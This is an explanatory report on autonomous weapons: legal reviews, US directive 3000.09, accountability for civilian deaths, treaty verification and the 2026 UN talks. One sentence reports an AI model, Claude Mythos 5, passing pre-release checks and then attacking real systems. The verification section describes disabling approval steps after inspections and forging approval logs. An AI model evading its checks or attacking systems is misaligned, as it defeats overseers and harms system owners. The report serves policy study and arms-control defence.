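In the scenario as it stands, the place and time are about as favourable as they could be, because the sector is small and has no civilians in it. A weapon that attacked only the defenders' anti-armour weapons would come close to the ICRC's limits, although soldiers would be standing beside those targets. A weapon that attacked anybody in the trenches would not come close, because it would need to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers in fog. Sari's approach would allow this second weapon if it could recognise them well enough, but nobody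 has published evidence that any machine can.

One variable that Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest is the possible presence of a small military medical post, with wounded soldiers mixed in among the troops. Before the post was there, a commander might have approved the profile "occupied bunker", using body heat to tell real positions from decoys. But a bunker full of wounded soldiers gives off body heat too, so the feature that made the profile reliable now leads the weapon to the medical post, although neither the robot nor its software has changed.

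If the commander knows which bunker holds the medical post, engineers can draw the firing boundary to exclude it. In the scenario, however, the commander knows only that a medical post may be there. Allowing fire only at positions that are shooting would probably spare the post, but it would also leave silent bunkers for the engineers to face when they come forward to clear a lane. A drone could look for stretchers once the fog lifts, but the attackers would then lose its cover. Or a soldier could watch the robot's camera and approve each shot, unless the electronic interference listed among the other variables cuts the link.

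In another scenario, enemy troops hold the middle and upper floors of apartment buildings, and civilians may be on the floors below. A boundary on a map is of little use because both groups have the same coordinates. Adding a height limit might help until the troops change floors, which they may do during the attack.

### Emblems that machines can read

Medical staff could also identify their post to the robots. A painted red cross works only if a soldier or robot can see it. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes two British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, that look almost identical except for the small red crosses on the medics' vehicle. Fog, dust or a low-resolution camera can hide the difference.

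Some weapons don't check for visible markings. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets, uses infrared and radar-type sensors to check an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. An armoured ambulance could match on all three, even if it were clearly marked as an ambulance.

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that several kinds of sensor could detect, combining passive markings with active signals such as a reply to a weapon's radar. Additional Protocol I already allows medical units to identify themselves with lights, radio signals and electronic markers. A standard signal would be much easier to test than a robot's ability to recognize a medic, because engineers could measure how often the robot receives the signal at 200 metres, through a wall or under jamming.

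Fighters might use the signal to protect themselves, so Hinck and colleagues consider encryption and authentication. In one common method, the robot would send a random number, and the beacon would return an answer that only a device with the right secret key could calculate. An enemy who recorded the answer couldn't reuse it, because the next number would be different. But this method can only confirm that the beacon is genuine, not that it is on an ambulance. Somebody could have stolen it and put it beside a machine gun. If that happened a few times, commanders would be tempted to ignore the signal, and real ambulances would lose its protection.

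An attacker may also misuse the emblem to find a hospital. A beacon reveals the hospital's location to anyone who can receive its signal, and some forces attack hospitals on purpose. Hinck and colleagues note that attacks have hit medical facilities even after the parties to a conflict received the facilities' coordinates. A hospital might therefore reasonably keep its beacon off.

The robot must never treat the lack of a beacon signal as permission to fire, because a medic may have no beacon, or one that is broken, jammed or switched off. In the invented village, a working beacon would probably save the medic, but the farmer and the child wouldn't have one, and the unconscious soldier couldn't switch one on.

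## What is checked before use, and who answers if civilians are killed?

Before a commander can give the village robot even a narrow order, the army has to decide that the weapon is lawful and reliable enough to use. If the robot later shoots the farmer, investigators will need the records of that decision to see who knew about the robot's errors.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For the village robot, they would also have to ask how it treats medics and wounded soldiers, because the robot has to tell them apart from lawful targets, which a soldier does when the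 weapon is a rifle. They could approve the robot with conditions, such as using it only against vehicles.

The article leaves the review procedure to each state. It doesn't require states to publish the results, and no outside body checks them. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but researchers have usually counted only about 20 that review new weapons systematically, though others may do so without announcing it. The United States isn't a party, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

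A single legal review is poorly suited to a weapon whose software changes often. A rifle will be much the same ten years after lawyers approve it, but the robot's onboard model may change whenever the enemy issues new uniforms. If a review takes three months and engineers retrain the model every three weeks, the army will have four newer versions by the time the lawyers approve one.

Lawyers could instead approve a range of versions in advance, such as all those that keep the same target profile and pass the same tests. That may be the only workable approach for a weapon that changes so often, but it shifts much of the burden to the testers. If the tests include only 30 medics, legal approval of every later version depends on how the robot treated those 30.

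### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense adds a policy review to the legal one. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

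Before development, these officials have to confirm that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the developers have a plan for realistic tests. Before fielding, they have to confirm that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

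The directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks. It requires a standard of testing that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The officials who approve the village robot would therefore have to judge for themselves whether 3,000 trials were enough.

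#### Exemptions and waivers

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles and similar objects. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, if the military doesn't intend them to work autonomously in any mode.

The village robot qualifies for neither exemption, because it attacks people without an operator selecting them. But if the army added an approval step and said it intended to use the robot only with that step, the same robot could avoid the senior review. If the radio link failed, a field commander would need specific approval to switch the step off, because the directive requires it for any use outside a weapon's exemption.

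The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A weapon that skips this review must still meet the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, but it would reach the field without the officials who are supposed to judge whether its tests were good enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. It also noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

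People disagree about how strict the review is. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision was mainly helpful, since it clarified the process without adding major new limits.

Outsiders have little evidence to settle this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. The department was still largely silent in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress learns more, because laws listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) require the Pentagon to notify it of waivers and to report every year until 2029 on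 the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

#### Retesting after a change

If an army retrains the robot to recognise new jackets, the directive requires it to test the robot again to check that the change hasn't degraded "critical safety features". Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, they must also test how it behaves in that state.

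A new senior review is needed only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Moving the robot from empty trenches to an inhabited village should clearly count as a substantial difference. Retraining it for the new jackets is harder to classify, because that might leave the robot's purpose unchanged but make it much worse at recognising hoes. Nobody would know until the retest, so its results should probably help decide whether the weapon goes back to the senior officials.

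#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. A commander who studied drone images of the village, set the target profile and activated the robot might satisfy the rule without learning that the farmer was there.

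Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The revised directive doesn't require a human in the loop either, since it sets out how officials can approve weapons without one.

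#### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned whether this left enough time to analyse the risks, including friendly fire and enemies manipulating hastily fielded weapons to provoke an incident. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated six months after its adoption.

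The deadline was 3 September. No replacement seems to have become public since, and Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 wording in November. The Pentagon has to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so the committees may hear of a revision before the public does.

Congress may also write the existing review into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft, finished by the Senate Armed Services Committee on 10 June, that would do this and require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and record how they selected targets. A robot that kept fighting after losing its radio link might not meet the supervision requirement, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted it.

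The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If a supervisor stopped the robot just before it shot the farmer, developers of other weapons could learn from the incident. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its supporters evidently see the rules as a condition for expanding autonomy rather than a way to prevent it.

#### Britain's approach

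Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Its military lawyers review new weapons at several stages of procurement. The government has published a description of the process but doesn't normally publish its findings on individual weapons.

British policy since 2022 has also ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as "appropriate levels" in the American rule, though the British wording sounds firmer. In both countries, an outsider who wanted to know how often the village robot shot protected people in tests would probably have only the government's assurance that the results were acceptable.

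### Can testing keep up?

Human Rights Watch argued in its June 2026 briefing that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Attackers can't limit a weapon's effects unless they can foresee them, which requires good tests. Withdrawing a faulty system after it has harmed people isn't enough, because those people would have served as test subjects.

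The briefing's examples are mostly about speed. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tried out a prototype called Project ASGARD, which was promised to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. American forces reportedly used Maven, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets in the campaign against Iran. These examples show how quickly armies are adopting the tools but are weaker evidence of inadequate testing, because a new system can also be well tested.

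The briefing focuses on software that advises people and excludes autonomous weapons. Its reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to the village robot, because nobody would check the untested software's output before the robot fired.

The best evidence of a strain on testing is the cuts to the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

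Under the directive, this office approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard. The armed services run many of the trials themselves, so a smaller office doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, but it leaves fewer people outside the programme to ask whether 3,000 images came from 3,000 scenes or only 30. Outside scrutiny matters because a service that has promised its commanders a robot by a deadline has some reason to make its own tests less demanding.

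The Defense Department official told NOTUS that the military complies fully with American law and its own policies. The White House memorandum requires rigorous testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Whether these instructions conflict depends largely on which tests officials consider unnecessary.

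### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that builds a model may refuse to let an army use it in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic did this in early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon had asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to relax many of its terms, but would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

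The company gave reliability as its reason for refusing the weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. This objection is about verifying performance, so better test results could in principle answer it. The company's later cybersecurity incidents give the objection some support, because Claude Mythos 5 passed its checks before release and then attacked real systems.

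After Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, officials worried that the company might try to restrict uses it disliked. An army that plans around a model has good reason not to let a supplier withdraw it during a war. The directive already requires testing, so officials could also argue that a supplier doesn't need its own veto over unreliable weapons. That argument would be stronger if outsiders could see how the Pentagon applies the directive. A supplier also knows some of its model's weaknesses better than a government tester does.

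On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. He allowed up to six months for the move away from its products. The Iran campaign, in which American forces reportedly used Claude, began the next day.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, a federal district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington denied its request for a stay. The cases were separate and both rulings were interim, although the Congressional Research Service describes the second as undoing the first. As of 21 April, neither court had made a final ruling on whether the government had acted lawfully.

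In April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was not about a known weapon.

Other suppliers face the same demand. Google, OpenAI and xAI, like Anthropic, each won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and an order from early 2026 called for vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. The White House went further in June with a memorandum under which no company may be able to disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to limited waivers.

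Under such terms, a supplier that found a dangerous fault in the village robot's model could warn the army but couldn't switch the robot off. The government would decide whether to keep using the robot, and it seems the government should also bear most of the responsibility.

### If the robot shoots the farmer

According to the Defense Department official, responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The ICRC likewise holds that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. But a court must still identify which person broke which rule, and what that person knew.

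The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. It can't avoid this responsibility by blaming the software. But if the commander took every feasible precaution and the robot still killed the farmer by mistake, there may have been no violation, and the farmer's family may have no right to compensation.

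States sometimes pay compensation without admitting legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million on those terms to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down eight years earlier.

#### What the commander has to have intended

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Whether the village commander was criminally responsible would depend heavily on what the commander knew.

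| What the commander knew | Likely answer under the statute |
|---|---|
| The target profile matched every man in the village, civilian or not | A war crime |
| The robot was practically certain to shoot the farmer | Arguably a war crime |
| The robot attacks about 2 per cent of the civilians it meets | Disputed, since knowing of a risk is not usually enough |
| The test report showed almost no errors, but the developer had falsified it | No war crime by the commander |

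A robot with a 2 per cent error rate poses a small risk to any one civilian, but in a place with 950 civilians it is virtually certain to attack some of them. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knew both figures was aware that this would happen in the ordinary course of events, which can count as intent under the statute. The defence could reply that the commander directed the attack at fighters and that the civilian deaths were incidental, much as Wood argues about the cleaners in the command centre.

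Some courts have not required certainty that civilians would be harmed. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, roughly the conscious acceptance of a serious risk, could be enough for a wilful attack on civilians, but that negligence could not. A commander who sent the robot in after reading a test report that showed a serious risk to civilians would therefore be at much greater legal risk than one who never asked for the report, which unfortunately gives commanders a reason not to ask.

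Human soldiers benefit from the same requirement. After American forces destroyed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. It said the strike wasn't a war crime because those involved hadn't known they were attacking a hospital.

National military law can cover some killings that are hard to prosecute as war crimes. American service members can face trial for dereliction of duty or negligent homicide, neither of which requires intent to kill civilians. If a commander ignored a written condition that the robot must not enter inhabited villages, one of these charges would probably fit better than a war crimes charge.

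#### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Broadly, this requires that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit a robot, even though the commander sent it and had authority over it, because the subordinate must have committed a crime and a robot can't form the intent that a crime requires. The commander would have to answer for their own decision to use the robot.

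The doctrine applies more easily to senior commanders. A general who learns that several officers are loading profiles that match every man in a village, and does nothing, could be responsible for those officers' crimes.

Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander approves a drone swarm attack on a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm searches for them one by one. If its attacks then violate the law, it is unclear whether command responsibility applies to the commander, who approved only the original target. Evidence that the commander knew that tanks often scatter and that the swarm would keep searching would greatly strengthen a case based on the commander's own conduct.

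#### The makers

The farmer's family could sue the company that built the robot, but in the United States they would probably lose. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and companies involved in building the Vincennes's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, ruling that the government's immunity for combat activities also protected the companies.

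American contractors have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988. It generally protects a company if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government about dangers the company knew about and the government didn't. This gives a developer a reason to disclose that its model confuses hoes with rifles, because it could lose the defence by hiding the problem. Even then, the immunity for combat activities might defeat the family's claim.

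### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could kill people and leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers can't fairly be blamed, because they may have warned that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong people, and they can't control what it does after it learns from experience. The commander can't predict or control its choices either, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

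Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. One reply is that people do blame the adults who send children into battle. Likewise, someone who sends out a weapon without good evidence of how it will behave has already done something wrong, and its unpredictability makes that decision worse.

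The reply seems right for an inadequately tested robot. If the army skipped the tests, or tested in empty trenches and then sent the robot into a village, somebody made that choice and can answer for it.

It works less well for a robot that passed demanding tests. Suppose its true wrongful attack rate is 1 in 1,000 and a fleet of them meets 10,000 protected people. The army should expect about ten wrongful attacks, even if every commander follows the rules. Human soldiers also make blameless mistakes, and law and morality allow for genuine accidents. But here someone approved the error rate in advance, knowing roughly how many people it would kill, so it is strange to treat all ten deaths as accidents in the same sense.

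The officials who approved the rate are better candidates for responsibility than the last person to press a button, because they chose what the army would tolerate and could have demanded more tests. Yet they would rarely be criminally liable, because they didn't intend any particular attack. The officials relied on the testers, who relied on the developer's data, and the commander relied on the officials' approval. The farmer could be killed even if each of them acted reasonably on what the others had reported.

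An army could make it clearer who is responsible for what by having named officials sign for the tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and each exception. The commander would sign for following those conditions in the village. If the robot shot the farmer, investigators could compare what each person had approved with the robot's records of what it did.

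## Could other states or inspectors confirm that limits are kept?

After an attack, investigators could sometimes establish whether a person had chosen the target, provided the army kept records that nobody could secretly alter. Inspectors could confirm much less before an attack, because the same robot can run with or without human approval, depending on its software.

Arms control has worked best for things inspectors can count. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and each missile had its own identification number. To cheat on a significant scale, a government would have had to build or move large objects without anyone noticing.

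Suppose a treaty required an operator to approve every attack by the village robot. An inspector might watch the robot find a dummy rifleman, send a picture and wait for permission. The next day a technician could install software that doesn't wait, and the army could update its other robots the same afternoon.

Checking a random sample of robots wouldn't solve this. If 1 per cent of 10,000 robots had the approval step switched off, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such robot (1 − 0.99^300). But the army could switch the step on in every robot before the inspection and off again afterwards. Even a check of all 10,000 would only show how they were set that day.

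States could get around this problem by regulating what a weapon can do, whatever mode it is in. In 2026 the United Nations expert group agreed on a definition, quoted by Lundgren and Wood, that covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. A robot with an optional approval step would arguably meet this definition whether or not that step was switched on. But almost any armed drone with a camera and a good enough computer may need only an update to gain that capability, and if a treaty allowed such weapons under human control, someone would still have to find out how an army had used them.

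Better tests of the robot wouldn't answer that question either, because testing a weapon is different from verifying a treaty, as the arms-control researcher Maaike Verbruggen stresses in the 2022 chapter *No, Not That Verification*. A robot could spare every civilian in 30,000 trials and still break a treaty that required human approval. It could also comply with that treaty and still shoot at the farmer, if its operator approved the shot.

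### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt by outsiders to establish whether a weapon chose its own targets was inconclusive. In March 2020, forces of Libya's internationally recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys.

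The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News outlets around the world took this to mean that a machine might have killed people on its own for the first time.

The panel's "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone carried out any particular attack. The panel did not describe a specific strike by a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode, identify anyone killed in one, or explain how it knew what the drone was programmed to do. It did document that the drone had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, which was what it had to investigate. The chief executive of STM, the drone's maker, later said that the Kargu-2 can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM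 had an obvious interest in saying so, and it had also advertised the drone's onboard machine learning.

An attack without a data link doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target. An operator may have marked a truck and lost the link seconds before the drone hit it. Or the operator may have marked only a stretch of road, and the drone may have found the truck itself minutes after losing the link. The wreckage and radio silence would be the same in both cases.

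A genuine log from the control station would settle most of this, because it would show whether the operator marked a target or just an area. The drone's memory could show which software it was running and when it locked on, although the explosion may have destroyed it. An intact Kargu-2 would show what the model could do, but not how an operator used a different one that day. Testimony from the crew would help, but crews have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much control the operator had.

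The Russian V2U drones in Ukraine left better evidence, because nobody could have controlled them in flight. But someone could have loaded a picture of one particular target before launch, and investigators would have to examine the stored targeting data to rule that out.

### What outsiders could examine

Researchers and governments have suggested several kinds of check, and each requires an army to give up some secrecy.

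| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | Who or what selected the target in a particular attack | False entries, and attacks that nobody recorded | Camera quality, operators' methods |
| Hardware and radio inspection | Whether an operator could control the weapon | Whether an operator did | Frequencies, defences against jamming |
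| Declarations | What a state admits to having and how it says it uses it | Anything the state leaves out | Which targets the weapon looks for |
| Shared test standards | How well a particular version performed | Which version an army uses, and how | Conditions in which the weapon fails |

#### Sealed logs

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed logs in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the army would record what the operator saw and which commands the operator gave. It would keep the recording and release it only if the attack were investigated.

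A cryptographic hash would stop the army from secretly editing the recording in the meantime. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of the video produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the string. Soon after each attack, the army would send the hash to an international body. If investigators later requested the recording, they would calculate its hash and check that it matched the one the army had sent.

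If the village robot shot the farmer, the recording might show an operator looking at a picture of a man with a long thin object and pressing "approve". Investigators would then know that the army had followed a treaty requiring approval, even if the operator had broken the law of armed conflict. If the treaty required a recording of every attack, a missing one could itself be a violation. The army would then have to explain the gap, and nobody would need to prove what the software had done.

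A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the army sealed it. The file could have been false from the start, for instance if a program had pressed "approve" for every target under an operator's name. Investigators might notice if every approval came exactly 0.2 seconds after the picture, though a careful forger would vary the delay. Requiring operators to sign approvals with a personal hardware key would make forgery harder, but an army could leave the key plugged in for the program to use.

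An army might also omit an embarrassing attack from its records. If every record carried a number and the hash of the record before it, deleting one would leave a detectable break in the sequence. That wouldn't reveal attacks by a robot that had never been part of the recording system, and in a war where both sides fly similar drones, each could blame the other for an unrecorded attack.

Logs are still useful when jamming cuts a drone's link. The drone can't transmit its last seconds, and if it explodes it destroys its own memory, but the control station still has the record up to the moment the link failed. That record shows whether the operator had already selected a target, which nobody could establish in Libya.

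An enemy could learn from the recordings how far the cameras see and how long operators take to answer. Sealing the recording of each attack separately would let an army release one and keep the rest secret. The number of hashes could also reveal how many attacks an army was making, though it could hide this by sending a fixed number every day, with hashes of dummy files making up the difference.

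#### Inspections, declarations and shared tests

Inspectors could open a robot and check whether it had a working link to an operator. They would learn more if engineers built the robot with a separate circuit that blocked the gun until a code arrived from the operator's console. Inspectors could trace the wires, confirm that the gun stayed blocked without the code, and seal the casing. The console could still send codes automatically, so inspectors would have to examine it too. An army that expected jamming would also have a strong reason to bypass the circuit.

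Armies would be reluctant to show foreign inspectors their robots' radios. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets a state cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check compliance. A similar arrangement might let inspectors examine a robot's firing circuit without seeing how its radio resists jamming.

Secrets are much harder to protect when inspectors examine the software. Inspectors could quickly check that the installed program matches the version the state declared by comparing the hashes of the two. But to know what the declared version does, they would need to study it, and anyone with a copy of the onboard model could search for patterns that fool it.

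Declarations would be easier to make but give weaker assurance. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". India also wanted states to compare how they put agreed principles into practice, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that had declared that its drones always wait for approval would find it harder to explain a strike by a drone that had no radio to receive it. But the state could still make a false declaration, and an honest one could help its enemies. For example, soldiers who learned that a robot attacks only vehicles would travel on foot to avoid it.

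Agreed test standards could specify, for example, how many separate scenes a test must include. This would help a government that buys robots but can't test them properly itself. States could share the method while keeping the results secret, since an enemy who learned that a robot fails in fog would know when to attack. But outsiders would then have to trust that the state had run the test and that its robots had passed.

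Logs seem the most useful of these checks because they record what an army did in a particular attack. They would work best together with a firing circuit that inspectors had examined, but checking them after an attack would not save civilians already killed in it.

A treaty can have some effect without verification. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, and armies have largely kept to it. But they gave up little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers. The temptation to cheat on limits to autonomous targeting would be greater, because it keeps a drone useful when its signals are jammed.

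### The rules under negotiation

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The treaty's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. The expert group developed this approach in a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. By early September 2026, more than 70 states supported the text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year before, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

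The June 2026 version led to a draft report in July. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft's first tier included a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second tier required human judgement and control, and specific measures to put them into practice. It also called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability comes closest to treaty verification, because an army that had to trace how its weapon selected a target would need records much like Gubrud and Altmann's. The other requirements concern how well the weapon performs and how its owners control it.

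#### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC urged states to start negotiating from this draft but thought any treaty would need more restrictions. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It also wanted the treaty to allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the rolling text included that restriction, but the July draft didn't.

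The ban on targeting people would rule out the village robot however well it performed. The ICRC has legal doubts about such weapons and also fears that they would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may generally use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires at anyone who matches a profile would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

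The ban would be only slightly easier to check than a rule requiring approval. Software for recognising people would look suspicious in a weapon with no radio link, but in a remote-controlled robot it might only help the operator notice someone. One update could then connect it to the trigger.

#### The changes in September

The experts met for the last time in the first week of September. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*) that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft.

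*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation, which reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions on the last day of UN talks on AI weapons. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted clauses resembled provisions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the United States apparently objected to them more as international commitments than as good practice.

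The loss of human review weakens verification, because if no rule requires a person to check the target, even an accurate log showing that nobody checked it doesn't reveal a violation.

The group adopted the shortened report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained the following week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control. According to the United Nations transcript, France listed "verification measures" among the report's contents but didn't explain what they were. It also named subjects the report had left out, including legal reviews of modified weapons, the technical features of tests, and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. A treaty that didn't cover modified weapons would do little to limit a robot once it had been updated.

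### The November 2026 conference

Supporters of a treaty then tried to use the report to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

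On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote did not bind the convention, where the consensus rule let a small minority prevail three weeks later.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Russia later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft. Jurist reports that governments will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol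 or a voluntary framework.

#### Why they disagree

The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons and prefers something closer to guidelines than a treaty. It told the September meeting that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. A hurried treaty could settle these difficult questions badly, but they also weaken the claim that existing law is enough, because lawyers still disagree about whether anyone must verify individual targets after a weapon is activated.

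Russia also says that existing law fully applies, and it told the meeting it had seen no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, autonomous weapons can reduce war's harm to civilians, and each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Letting each state decide would make treaty verification almost impossible, since inspectors can't check compliance with a standard that each state sets for itself.

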